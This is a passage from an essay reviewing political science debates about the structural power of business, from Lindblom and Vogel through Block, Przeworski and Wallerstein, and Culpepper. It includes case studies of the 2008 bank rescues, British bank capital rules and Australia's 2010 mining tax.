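Lindblom also answered those who blamed failed reform on social inertia. He pointed again to the change in sexual morality, and to the large formal organisations that had taken over almost every kind of cooperation. A generally inert society would not have changed in these ways, so he looked for an obstacle that blocks some changes but not others.

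But one of Lindblom's own examples shows how much the obstacle can vary. He wrote that Americans could hardly imagine putting worker participation in management on the legislative agenda, because it would disturb business confidence so much. Six years earlier, West Germany had passed a law giving employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though shareholders kept the deciding vote in a tie. In *Theory*, Paster asks how capitalist societies came to adopt such rights, and costly social benefits, if employers are as privileged as Lindblom believed.

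## The pluralist reply: business is powerful but can be beaten

Like West German employers, American companies also lost on issues they cared about. David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, observed that they had lost repeatedly in the decade before Lindblom published *Politics and Markets*. In *The Power of Business in America* (1983), Vogel argued against the writers who called business privileged and sorted their case into four claims: business defines the political agenda, it gets more than its share of the benefits, officials must keep it confident, and it organises and persuades better than anyone else.

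Vogel's case against them is mostly a record of business defeats. Congress passed as many consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous seventy-five years, and business initiated only a handful of them. Congress also passed major laws on the environment, air pollution, workplace safety and water pollution between 1969 and 1972. *Business and American Politics*, Edsall's 1990 review of Vogel's later book, quotes a list of other losses from those years, including a smaller tax break for oil companies and a ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television. The number of federal staff enforcing the new regulatory laws grew from 9,707 in 1970 to 52,098 in 1975, according to Vogel's figures, cited in Elinson's *Shifting Coalitions* (2015).

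A loose alliance of consumer, environmental, feminist and civil rights organisations won these fights, with occasional help from the unions and a sympathetic press. Lindblom could call all of these issues secondary, since private ownership survived. But Vogel thought the new rules affected nearly every important decision a large firm made, and Lindblom's theory becomes much less interesting if it treats them as minor losses.

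### Why business recovered

Vogel's book *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) also covers business's political recovery. Companies responded to the defeats by organising. Edsall reports that the number of corporations with registered lobbyists rose from 175 in 1971 to 650 in 1979, and that General Motors increased its Washington staff from three to twenty-eight. Mobil's advertisement attacking Lindblom appeared during this campaign. Between 1978 and 1981 Congress defeated a labour law reform and a proposed consumer protection agency, and cut corporate taxes to their lowest level since the Second World War.

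Vogel explained the fall and rise of business influence mainly by the state of the economy. Business lost influence during the long boom that ended in 1973 and regained it during the stagnation that followed. In Kirkus Reviews' (1989) summary of the thesis, corporations have the most political power when their economic power is under threat.

Vogel's argument is close to Lindblom's. If politicians give way to business when jobs are scarce, it is probably because they fear losing more jobs, which is the mechanism Lindblom describes. Vogel disagrees about how steadily it operates. In a boom, officials may reasonably guess that firms can absorb the cost of cleaner air and still find investment worthwhile.

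The economy doesn't explain everything, though. Vogel himself thought that business influence probably reached its low point during the recession of 1974–75, because the recession came just after the Arab oil embargo and Richard Nixon's resignation. Edsall describes how Congress took back some of companies' 1981 tax breaks in 1982, when unemployment was around 10 per cent. The law raised business taxes by $103.3 billion over five years. In both recessions, public anger at business or its tax breaks seems to have outweighed any fear of discouraging investment.

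Elinson offers a different explanation for the early defeats. Nixon, a Republican, actively supported much of the new regulation because he wanted the votes of people who cared about labour, consumer and environmental issues. He could risk annoying business because it had no other party to turn to. In Elinson's view, business recovered partly by regaining a stronger position among Republicans. This explanation is still pluralist because it treats business as one member of a coalition, which can take its support for granted.

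Firms also differ in political skill. Pharmaceutical companies received large tax breaks for moving production to Puerto Rico but failed to defend them properly in the 1970s. Wilson (2001), reviewing Sandra Suárez's history of the episode, reports that Congress restricted the breaks and the companies mobilised much more effectively when the issue returned in 1986 and 1993. The companies could presumably have threatened to move production in all three fights. If officials had anticipated that threat as Lindblom described, the firms' lack of effort in the 1970s should have mattered less.

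### Vogel's objections to the theory

A defender of Lindblom might accept all this history and say that business still starts from a different position. Vogel made three objections to this argument in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987).

He argued that Lindblom exaggerates how much investment decisions determine the economy's performance. In a note, he cited an estimate from *The Economist* that companies with twenty or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. The figure weakens the idea that governments depend on a few giant corporations, but it does less damage to Lindblom's argument about automatic punishment, which does not require the firms to be large.

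Vogel also thought Lindblom underestimated what politicians can do to influence business decisions. Skidelsky had already made a similar point about government purchases.

The third objection is that business people, as Vogel wrote, are not unique in needing inducements to perform their social role. A government that wants nurses or soldiers without conscripting them must also make the job worth taking, and hospitals and the army suffer if too few people apply. On this view, Lindblom treated a general feature of free societies as if it were specific to business.

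Lindblom's best answer is probably that firms need inducements across a wider range of policy than other groups do. A government can usually satisfy nurses with better pay and conditions, but almost any policy can affect a firm's profits, so firms need inducements in tax, labour, environmental and trade law. The difference is large, but it is one of degree. Vogel concluded that interest-group analysis was adequate for studying corporate power. In *The new political science of corporate power* (1987), he described the pluralist view that business power varies with public opinion, the economy, the skill and resources of particular companies, and the strength of their opponents.

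### Counting wins and losses

Vogel relied on history, so readers may suspect that he chose years that suited his argument. Mark Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, instead studied postwar lawmaking systematically. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, to identify issues on which business was united. According to American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, he examined well over two thousand issues.

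Surprisingly, Smith found that a united business community tended to lose unless the public was on its side. He argues that the issues that unite firms, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most press coverage and the best-organised opponents. Voters therefore learn where their representatives stand, and the representatives become more careful to follow public opinion.

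Smith also tested Lindblom's mechanism. If officials defer to business because they fear unemployment, policy should move towards business when the economy is weak. He found no evidence that it does. This counts against Vogel's explanation at least as much as Lindblom's, even though Wilson groups Smith with Vogel among the critical pluralists. Vogel's explanation requires business influence to rise in bad times. Lindblom could say that officials worry about investment every year, so comparing good years with bad ones would not reveal the effect of that worry.

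Wilson admired Smith's book but thought it risky to reject a theory because a statistical model showed no relationship, especially between things as hard to measure as public opinion and pro-business policy. The Chamber is also an imperfect guide to what business wants. In interviews that Wilson reviews alongside the book, Cathie Jo Martin found considerable support for national health insurance among government-relations executives, but small businesses had more influence than large corporations in bodies like the Chamber. Business may therefore have been less united on some issues than it appears in Smith's data.

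Smith was not entirely reassured, because he worried about technical issues on which business has no serious opposition and found signs that business had shifted public opinion by funding sympathetic think tanks. The think tank finding gives some support to Lindblom's claim about circularity, although Wilson warns that the correlation could easily be spurious. The finding also makes Smith's main result less reassuring, because public opinion is a weaker check on business if business helps to form it.

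For their 2009 book, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues drew a random sample of nearly one hundred issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, identified the sides, and compared each side's resources with the outcome. They found almost no relationship between the two, which is striking given how unequal the resources are. *Goodbye to Pluralism?* cites an estimate that corporations and trade associations now outspend unions and groups such as environmental and consumer organisations on lobbying by 34 to 1, up from 22 to 1 in 1998.

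Part of the explanation is that rich groups do not all take the same side. A hospital chain might ally with a patients' charity against an insurer and a consumer group, so that both coalitions have money. The other part is that most attempts to change policy fail, whoever makes them. But that failure rate is also consistent with business being powerful, because a group that likes existing policy wins whenever nothing changes. If business won the important arguments twenty years ago, it can now spend very little and still get its way, and the correlation between money and success will look weak.

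Hart points out a simpler problem with some of the older research on interest groups: Jack Walker's two major surveys left individual firms out of their samples, although companies usually outnumber associations in studies that count both.

### Gilens and Page

The best-known evidence against the pluralist reply is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy and recorded whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then estimated how much the outcome depended on the views of average citizens and of people at the ninetieth percentile of income, and on the positions of business groups and of mass-based groups such as unions.

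Average citizens had little or no independent influence, though they still got what they wanted when richer people or organised groups wanted it too. Affluent citizens had the largest effect, almost twice that of business groups, which had about twice the effect of mass-based groups.

These findings count against the more optimistic pluralists, but they do not clearly vindicate Lindblom. American Affairs reports that in these data the average business group did about as well as the average mass-based group. Business had more influence overall because it had more groups, an advantage that interest-group theory can explain. The affluent cannot be treated as a stand-in for business either, because their preferences were only weakly related to those of business groups, and few households at the ninetieth percentile own or run a large company.

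Critics have concentrated on the finding about average citizens. *When Do the Rich Win?*, a 2017 article by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that the rich and the middle class agree on most policies, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree. The estimate of who has independent influence therefore rests on a fairly small set of disagreements. This criticism largely doesn't apply to the result for business groups. Both results are limited by the sample, which contains only proposals that somebody thought worth asking the public about and so excludes most technical rules and anything that politicians never discussed.

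Smith concluded that public opinion decides whether business wins, while Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens' opinions hardly matter. Both can be true, because Smith studied issues that united business and drew heavy press coverage, where voters are most likely to be paying attention. The public support that mattered in his cases may also have often come from the better-off, whose views his argument would not have separated from everyone else's.

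### The proposals nobody makes

All these studies begin with issues that reached public debate. Critics of pluralism had objected to this starting point since the 1960s. E. E. Schattschneider wrote that some issues "are organized into politics while others are organized out", and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called the second kind non-decisions. A weak group may see that it would lose, or that a powerful opponent would retaliate, and decide not to raise the issue.

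Suppose voters would favour a hundred reforms that business opposes. Officials quietly drop eighty because they fear that investment would fall. The other twenty go to a vote, and business loses ten. A researcher who studies only the votes will report that business loses half the time, although it lost on only ten of the hundred reforms.

The pluralist Nelson Polsby defended studying open conflict as the nearest thing to an experiment on who has more power. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi replied that open conflict becomes less likely as power becomes more unequal, so researchers who look only at conflicts will tend to find that power is balanced. *Goodbye to Pluralism?* applies this argument to Smith and describes his two thousand issues as the tip of an iceberg.

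The pluralists had a good answer, which was to ask where the eighty reforms came from. If nobody proposed them, how does the critic know that voters wanted them, or that fear of business stopped them? Perhaps there were only five. A critic who can choose the number can make business seem as powerful as he likes, and no election result or Act of Congress could prove him wrong.

Both sides seem right about the other's weakness, but power without open conflict sometimes leaves evidence. American Affairs describes a comparative study of the 2008 bank rescues in the United States and five European countries. Governments, supervisors and central banks designed the rescue plans, often against the wishes of individual banks that said they needed only temporary funds. Except in France and Denmark, the banks did little to organise collectively. A study of lobbying would have found the industry weak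 and disorganised, yet governments rescued it because they could not risk its collapse.

### Evidence that would separate them

The most promising approach is to compare places that had the same problem but depended on business to different degrees. Matthew Crenson did this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), using two badly polluted, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962, and for much of that time the company hardly needed to say anything. But the cities differed in other ways. Gary also had a strong party machine, which may have had its own reasons for avoiding the subject.

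A larger study could choose in advance a list of reforms already adopted in other jurisdictions and measure public support for each. That would answer the complaint that critics invent the missing proposals. Lindblom's argument predicts that the reforms would disappear early, in drafts and budget forecasts, wherever local jobs depended most on the affected firms, even if those firms had no lobbyists there. A pluralist would expect lobbying, public support and the strength of rival groups to explain where the reforms disappeared, and if they did, structural power would add little to the explanation.

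Researchers could also study investment during Vogel's own period in the industries that the laws of 1969–72 hit hardest. If those firms kept investing much as similar firms did elsewhere, officials had less to fear than Lindblom thought. If investment fell and Congress retreated because of it, some of the victories that Vogel credited to better organisation were delayed automatic punishment. The effect of the laws would be hard to isolate, because the oil embargo of 1973 damaged many of the same industries at almost the same time.

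## The class-analysis view: states depend on capital as a whole

Vogel thought Lindblom had exaggerated the power of business, while Marxists thought he had described it fairly well but misunderstood its source. In their view, what Lindblom called a privilege is the ordinary power of the class that owns the economy, and he was wrong to hope that democracies could remove it through gradual reform.

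Marxists disagreed about how this class gets its way. Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Doesn’t Rule — But It’s Got Veto Power* (2021) traces their renewed interest in the question to the economic stagnation and class conflict of the 1970s. The orthodox view was that capitalists use the state as a tool. Critics called this instrumentalism and pointed out that a state sometimes has to hurt most capitalists to help capitalism, for example by restricting the export of capital. They concluded that the state must have "relative autonomy" from the capitalist class.

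In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977, reprinted in Jacobin in 2020), the sociologist Fred Block argued that relative autonomy turns back into instrumentalism. If capitalists can restrain the state whenever it goes too far, they must be well organised and understand what capitalism needs in the long run, so they control the state after all. Block thought most capitalists understand their own interests as capitalists but not those long-run needs. He therefore had to explain why governments look after capitalism when nobody is directing them to.

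### Officials and business confidence

Block called the people who run the government state managers. He argued that investors collectively have a veto over policy because state managers of every party depend on them to keep the economy going. Lindblom made much the same argument in the same year. Block added that a slump also reduces tax revenue and makes it harder for the government to borrow.

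Block was also more specific than Lindblom about what officials watch. He called it business confidence, the sum of firms' judgements about whether taxes are likely to rise, whether workers are under control and whether the government will interfere with business. He included the judgements of foreign bankers and currency traders. Business confidence is a crude measure, because investors consider politics only as it affects their markets. French business people welcomed Louis Bonaparte's coup in 1851 because it promised order, although he was overthrowing their own representatives in parliament.

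Investment can fall without any agreement among companies, so Hart's objection that there is no such thing as "business" barely weakens this argument. Block therefore treated lobbying and campaign money as "the icing on the cake" of class rule. He thought that capitalists who enter government become atypical of their class because they have to start seeing the world as officials do.

Block illustrated the veto with a left-wing government that wins an election and attempts major reforms. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's money. If the government presses on, firms raise prices to protect their profits, capital leaves, and the government imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. These controls frighten domestic firms, which stop investing. The government could take over the firms, but it has promised voters a gradual transition and lacks support for anything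 so drastic. It then loses an election or its parliamentary majority, or the army removes it. Block thought conspiracies against such a government were "basically superfluous".

He had Chile in mind, where the army overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973. But France is a better case than Chile for showing that conspiracies are unnecessary, because Chile had plenty of them, including covert action by the United States. François Mitterrand's Socialist government increased spending and redistributed income after 1981, while the other large economies were in recession. Inflation and the trade deficit grew, the currency markets forced a series of devaluations, and the government turned to austerity without anyone having to plot against it. Still, some of the trouble came from expanding while France's customers were cutting back, which would have strained the balance of payments even if French firms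 had liked the government.

### Why the state grew anyway

Almost any extension of the state tends to lower business confidence, even reforms that would help capitalism. Governments nevertheless grew enormously in the twentieth century. Block argued that this happened because workers pushed for it and officials had their own reasons to agree. Officials fear unrest as well as a fall in investment, and their powers grow along with the state. They therefore make concessions, but in a form that investors can tolerate. If workers demand more education, for example, the government may expand the schools and have them teach what employers want.

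Larger reforms are possible only when the veto weakens, which Block thought happens in major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a war the government controls the movement of money abroad, military orders keep people employed, and a company that cut back in protest would look unpatriotic. In a depression investment has already collapsed, so firms have little left to withdraw. As the economy recovers, firms again have investment to withdraw, and business regains its veto. Officials then drop some of the new measures and tend to keep those that suit capitalism best.

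Block's main example is the New Deal. In the 2020 epilogue, he argues that the Depression freed Franklin Roosevelt from having to reassure investors, so Roosevelt could make his neighbour Henry Morgenthau Treasury secretary and take the country off the gold standard. Capital did not flee, because nowhere else looked safer. The chronology is wrong. Roosevelt's first Treasury secretary was the industrialist William Woodin, who was in office when the United States left gold in 1933. Morgenthau succeeded him in 1934. The break with gold still supports Block's argument, but Morgenthau's appointment supports it less than he suggests.

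Block and Vogel seem to contradict each other, since Vogel thought that business gains influence in hard times. Both could be right if business is strongest in a moderate slump, when jobs are scarce but firms still have investment to withhold. Smith found no such pattern in postwar lawmaking, but that does not settle the matter, because there was no depression in those years. Block does not specify how bad times must get before they weaken business instead of strengthening it, which is a gap in the theory.

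### Manley's charge against the revised pluralists

In his 1982 presidential address, "Another State of Mind", Lindblom invited political scientists to research questions that Marx and other radicals had raised, although, according to Manley, Lindblom thought the radical model was badly flawed. In a book published that year, Dahl argued that socialism was compatible with pluralist democracy because a socialist economy could be highly decentralised.

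Manley thought these concessions had made the theory incoherent. He charged that Dahl and Lindblom deplored results that their own commitments helped to preserve. They wanted wealth and income redistributed but never said how much inequality would be just. In 1979 Dahl even argued against attempting direct redistribution, because he thought it unlikely to succeed in a system where intense minorities are powerful. He preferred to limit the political effects of wealth through measures such as controls on campaign contributions. Dahl and Lindblom's "major structural reforms" would change how institutions make decisions but not the class structure. They also defended the independence of organisations in general, although businesses can use that independence to resist equality.

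Dahl and Manley also disagreed about ownership. Dahl held that managers control large corporations and shareholders mostly don't, so the question of who controls a firm comes before the question of who owns it. Manley answered that managers have to earn a return for the owners, who therefore control what matters without running the firms themselves. This seems a fair criticism of Dahl, but it does not show that changing the owner would be enough, for the reason Lindblom gave about publicly owned firms.

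Manley wrote that, from the class perspective, inequality was as likely to be significantly reduced under capitalism "as the meek are to inherit the earth". The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Block, no defender of capitalism, credits the New Deal with a significant reduction in inequality. He also reports that the top tenth of American households received 34.6 per cent of income in 1980 and 50.5 per cent in 2018. The country was capitalist throughout, so capitalism alone cannot explain the increase.

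Lindblom and Dahl both replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, Dahl in *Comment on Manley* (1983), and Manley answered them in *Pluralism and Class* (1984). Their earlier books already contained points they could use in their defence. In 1977 Lindblom had warned against overestimating how much class obstructs a fuller democracy. Dahl had pointed out in 1982 that every polyarchy had a mostly private economy, and that no country with a mainly state-owned or socially owned economy was a polyarchy. Dahl didn't think this proved that democracy needs capitalism, but Manley still has to explain how organisations would stay independent of the government without private ownership.

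Manley could be right about the inconsistency without having a better programme. Other scholars soon used a formal model to examine his separate claim that capitalism rules out substantial redistribution.

### A tax that leaves investment alone

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined what they called the "central and only distinctive claim of Marxist political theory", that every government under capitalism must respect the essential interests of those who own productive wealth. They concluded that the claim is false of policies already in place. With the right taxes and transfers, a government can bring about almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners, and private investment will continue.

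The argument depends on a tax on capitalists' consumption, which falls on profits that owners take out of their businesses to spend and exempts whatever they reinvest. Suppose an owner has 100 of profit, can earn 10 per cent by reinvesting it, and faces a constant tax of 40 per cent. She can take the 100 out today, pay 40 and consume 60. Or she can reinvest all of it, take out 110 next year, pay 44 and consume 66, which is still 10 per cent more than 60. The tax leaves her with less to spend whichever she chooses, but gives her no reason to prefer spending to investing. An ordinary 40 per cent tax on investment income would take 4 of the 10 she earned by reinvesting and cut her return to 6 per cent.

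The result changes if she expects the tax to rise. If it is 20 per cent today and she expects 40 per cent next year, she can consume 80 now or 66 later. She would lose by investing, so she takes more out now and invests less.

| Tax today | Tax expected next year | Consumption if she spends 100 now | Consumption next year if she reinvests | Return on waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 110 | 10% |
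| 40% | 40% | 60 | 66 | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 66 | −17.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 60 | 88 | 47% |

Przeworski and Wallerstein wrote that the state may depend on capital in a dynamic sense, meaning that investors may cut investment when they anticipate a policy, even if they would not cut it once the policy was settled. In the example, even a one-in-three chance of the rise lowers the expected return from 10 per cent to less than 1. Investment could therefore fall under a conservative government merely because the opposition was doing well in the polls.

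A government could avoid this by imposing the tax overnight, but democracies struggle to do that because parties put taxes in their manifestos and legislatures debate them for months. Surprising investors would also lead them to expect more surprises. The drop in investment should end once the tax is in force and investors believe it will stay where it is, but ministers may back down or be voted out before then.

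The result matters for Lindblom's automatic punishment as well as for Marxism. The governor in the earlier example lost her food plants because the safety tests lowered the return on building them. A constant tax on withdrawn profits would not have lowered that return, so the punishment depends on the form a policy takes and not just on how much it costs business. But many policies can't take this form. A safety rule or a higher minimum wage raises costs directly, and the government would have to compensate firms to keep investment from falling.

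### What the model assumes, and what happens when capital can leave

The example works only if owners invest in order to consume later, but some may also want to keep control of a company or weaken a government they dislike. It also requires that tax officials can tell investment from consumption, which is hard when a company jet can be either, and that investors believe the rate will last. Investors who bring in new money have no local profits to shelter from the tax, so the government would have to give them a grant to match the exemption.

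The model also deals with who gets the income, not who makes the decisions. Under the 40 per cent tax, private owners still choose what to build and where. Manley argued that Marx considered distribution superficial compared with ownership of the means of production, and a Marxist who agrees could accept the whole proof without giving up much. The proof is a stronger objection to the popular version of the theory, in which redistribution always drives investment away.

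Wallerstein and Przeworski later addressed the objection that capital can go abroad. They pointed out that exports and imports of capital had grown twice as fast as trade in goods since 1980, as one rich country after another lifted its capital controls. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995) concludes that this mobility tightens the limits on taxing capital only when investors expect taxes to rise.

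The same owner's choices show why. This assumes that the government taxes profits as they leave the country and that foreign governments take nothing more. Under the constant 40 per cent tax, she pays 40 to move her 100 abroad, invests the remaining 60 at 10 per cent and has 66 next year, the same as if she had stayed. If she expects the tax to rise from 20 to 40 per cent, she can move 80 abroad now and have 88 next year, against 66 at home. Open borders let her move all of her money before the tax rises, whereas with closed borders she could avoid the higher tax only by spending the money at once, and most people want to spend only so much.

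Wallerstein and Przeworski therefore doubted that capital mobility explained why governments had cut taxes on capital over the previous fifteen years. But their conclusion applies only to governments that use the right tax, so a government that relies on an ordinary tax on investment income still has reason to worry about its neighbours' rates.

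## The conditional view: business power varies with exit, attention and belief

A neighbour's tax rate matters more to an American state than to most countries, because a company can leave Ohio for Indiana without changing its currency, language or many of its customers. The same firms might therefore be powerful in a state capital and much weaker in Washington. Since about 2000, several political scientists have built on observations like this. They agree with Lindblom that structural power is real and with Vogel that business often loses, and they try to explain when business is powerful and when it loses.

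Hacker and Pierson derive the idea that business power varies from Lindblom's own mechanism. If officials defer to business because they fear that investment will fall, they should defer less when they don't expect it to. A policy that helps some firms and hurts others gives officials mixed signals about investment. A well-founded fear of lost investment may rule out a large payroll tax, but it doesn't determine whether to phase in a small one over two years or three, so firms still have to lobby over the details.

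### Employers before and after the Depression

Hacker and Pierson tested this on American social policy in the first half of the twentieth century. Before 1929 the federal government left almost all social policy to the states, which mainly passed laws that employers would accept. Laws compensating injured workers spread quickly after 1910. Employers were tired of unpredictable lawsuits, and 95 per cent of those surveyed by the National Association of Manufacturers favoured automatic compensation. Old-age pensions, which would have cost more, spread very little. By 1929 six states had pension laws, all of which let counties opt out, and about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension. Fifteen states passed minimum wages for women, but few of those states had much industry. In the industrial Midwest and Northeast only Massachusetts passed one, and its law relied on bad publicity instead of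 penalties.

State and local governments were spending freely on things that attracted investment. Education and highways grew from 41.5 per cent of their budgets in 1902 to 52.1 per cent in 1927, while the share for public welfare fell from 3.3 per cent to 1.9. A general American distrust of public spending therefore does not easily explain why welfare received so little.

Lobbying could also produce the same pattern, since employers were best organised where there was most industry. Reformers' response to the problem is better evidence of structural power. They drafted model laws for many states to pass together and tried to negotiate interstate compacts. This work was slow and nearly hopeless, and it made sense only if they thought fear of losing business to other states was a major reason individual states did not act alone.

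The Depression had already caused investment to collapse, as Block also stressed, and it moved social policy to Washington, where a firm could not escape a law by moving to another state. In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which created national old-age insurance and pushed every state to adopt unemployment insurance. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, one of the few sympathetic executives, estimated that about 5 per cent of employers wanted anything like it. Groups of employers made three visible attempts to change the bill, including an amendment to exempt firms with their own pension plans, and all three failed.

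It is hard to say which of the two changes mattered more. Investment was as depressed in 1933 as in the run-up to the act, yet the states still did very little. Only Wisconsin had unemployment compensation running before the federal law was imminent, and legislators had tailored it to meet employers' main objections. This suggests that the move to Washington mattered more, though the states were also short of money. Roosevelt's landslides and the mass movements of the unemployed and the elderly had meanwhile weakened business as a lobby, so some of the change had nothing to do with structural power.

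Business still had some power. Concern about business confidence helped persuade the administration to phase in payroll taxes over three years. Southern Democrats, who held senior positions in Congress and wanted to protect their region's low-wage economy, helped weaken federal control over the programmes. Congress also left farm and domestic workers out of the social insurance programmes, and this excluded three-fifths of Black Americans.

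The political scientist Peter Swenson argues instead that reformers designed the act so that employers would come to support it, and many later did. Hacker and Pierson reply that employers were adapting to a law they could not repeal. Many firms, for instance, learned to count the public pension towards the private one they had promised. In a 1939 survey by *Fortune*, only about a quarter of executives wanted to keep Social Security as it was. Edwin Witte, the act's chief architect, thought Congress would very probably pass unemployment insurance "whether a single employer is for it or not". His remark is hard to reconcile with Swenson's view, and it is also a reason to be cautious about a company's praise for a rule that has already become inevitable.

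### Quiet politics

Social policy moved to Washington only after an economic catastrophe, but public attention can change in a week. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The subject suits his purpose because voters rarely take an interest in it, even though jobs and whole companies are at risk.

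Managers mostly got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes this to their expertise, their place on the committees that write the rules and their influence over press coverage, and much less to campaign donations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, describes a Dutch committee on takeovers. Managers dominated it and their highest priority was to keep their companies' takeover defences, so the lack of change that made the committee look like a failure suited them.

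Culpepper (2012) concludes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience means how much the public cares about an issue. Most politicians won't spend time learning company law if voters won't reward them for it, so they defer to people who already know it. Once voters are angry, expertise counts for less and a politician can gain by opposing business. This fits Smith's finding that business often loses on conspicuous issues on which businesses are united.

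The argument works better for lobbying than for investment. Voters who have never heard of a takeover rule will still notice a closed factory and may blame the government for it. Public attention tends to weaken business when it falls on the rule and strengthen it when it falls on the jobs at risk. Much of the fighting over a noisy issue is therefore about whether the public should focus on the rule or the jobs.

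Ten years later, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, judged that quiet politics was still thriving, even though populist parties were attacking corporate elites in many countries. Governments make far more rules than voters can follow, and a prominent dispute over one rule leaves voters even less attention for the rest.

### Why HSBC could refuse

The bank rescues of October 2008 drew wide public attention. The American and British governments wanted all their large banks to take public capital, including the healthy ones. If only weak banks took it, depositors and lenders would know which banks to avoid. Taxpayers also stood to gain from owning part of a bank that was likely to recover.

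Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the two rescues in a 2014 article. In Washington, Treasury secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks, and they agreed to take a combined $125 billion. The chairman of Wells Fargo objected but gave way. His bank earned nearly all its money in the United States and would keep needing its regulators' goodwill. In London, HSBC refused. It earned most of its revenue outside Britain and could raise capital on its own, so the British government had much less leverage over it. The plan to recapitalise the whole industry failed, and Britain ended up with large stakes in the weakest banks.

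The explanation is neat, and it is surprising that HSBC was strong in Britain because Britain was a small part of its business. But the comparison involves only two countries and a handful of banks. The terms also differed, since Britain charged 12 per cent a year on its preference shares and the United States began at 5, so a healthy American bank had less reason to refuse public capital. Barclays depended more on Britain than HSBC did, yet it also avoided public capital, by raising money from investors in the Gulf.

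The article's more lasting contribution is its argument that structural power can be deliberate as well as automatic, a distinction Lindblom had blurred. HSBC's managers knew exactly what the government wanted and used their position to turn it down. Culpepper and Reinke argue that this was still structural power, because it came from the balance of dependence between the bank and the state, not from better lobbying. Governments can hold structural power too, as the US government did over American banks.

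This is compatible with the evidence that most banks did little to organise during the rescues, and with Woll's (2016) conclusion that finance is strongest when it stays collectively inactive. One bank could defy a government on its own, and the industry as a whole still gained by not organising.

### When a firm threatens to leave

An open threat to leave mixes structural and instrumental power, as does a bluff about cutting investment. A firm that nobody depends on can hire the same lobbyists to deliver the same message and have no effect.

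Two comparisons help show how much each kind of power contributed. If officials would have given way even had the firm kept silent, the threat added little to the automatic effect. If they would have ignored the same words from a firm they could easily do without, skilful lobbying can't be the whole explanation. Researchers can seldom observe either alternative directly, but they can get some idea from drafts written before the threat and from how officials treated smaller firms with similar complaints.

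A public threat to leave may also be a sign of weakness, since a company would have little need to make one if officials already feared its departure. Hacker and Pierson suggest that firms turn to political action when structural power fails to protect them.

### What officials believe

Officials respond to what they think firms will do, and they can be wrong. Bell and Hindmoor (2017) centre their argument on this in *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*. A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. British banks held capital worth about 30 per cent of their assets in the nineteenth century, but 2.5 per cent just before the 2008 crisis.

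When regulators proposed to raise the requirement, the banks warned that they would have to lend less in the middle of a recession. An international bank lobby forecast that a 2 per cent increase would destroy nine million jobs. Ministers took these warnings seriously. George Osborne, who became chancellor in 2010, worried that too much regulation would bring the "stability of the graveyard".

From about 2011, officials at the Bank of England attacked the reasoning. Capital is one of the ways a bank funds its loans, but the banks spoke of it as if it were cash they had to set aside. Suppose a bank has £100 of loans, with £3 from shareholders and £97 borrowed. If it raises another £7 from shareholders and borrows £7 less, it still has £100 of loans, but it can now lose £10 rather than £3 before it is insolvent.

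The banks' better argument was that shareholders expect a higher return than lenders. If shareholders want 10 per cent and lenders 4, the switch raises the yearly cost of funding the loans from £4.18 to £4.60, and borrowers may have to pay the difference. The officials replied that shareholders want such a high return partly because shares are risky when a bank has little capital. If more capital made the shares safe enough for shareholders to accept 5.8 per cent, the cost would still be £4.18. They also pointed out that lenders accept low interest from big banks because they expect the government to rescue the banks, so debt is cheap partly because the public subsidises it.

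In March 2013 the regulators required banks to raise another £27 billion, and the banks' core capital rose from 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2011 to more than 11 per cent by 2015. The banks also stopped saying that higher requirements would reduce lending. Most business investment still relied on bank loans, so Bell and Hindmoor conclude that the country's dependence on banks had barely changed. Officials, however, had changed their beliefs about what the banks would do.

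The government had also moved bank regulation to new bodies inside the Bank of England, whose members did not face voters, and a scandal over the rigging of a benchmark interest rate had made the banks even less popular. Bell and Hindmoor admit that they can't fully separate these influences. If lending had depended on banks holding little capital, requiring them to hold more would have cut lending sharply whatever officials believed, and ministers would have noticed. Beliefs probably matter most before anyone knows how firms will react, which is when governments make most of their decisions.

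HSBC and Standard Chartered, another international bank, had more success when they objected to a levy on banks' borrowing and repeated earlier threats to move abroad. In 2015 Osborne cut the levy but added a tax on bank profits. He did not change the capital rules. Officials had a good answer to the claim about lending, but they could not prove that HSBC would stay.

### The Australian mining tax

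In Australia, beliefs worked in favour of business. In 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government proposed a 40 per cent tax on mining companies' profits above a normal return. The companies seemed to have little leverage because ore deposits can't move, although they could still build their next mines in other countries. The Independent's editorial at the time, *The real political power Down Under*, called the tax economically sound and said there was no evidence that it would stall investment. Within two months Rudd's party had replaced him, and his successor swapped the tax for a much narrower one.

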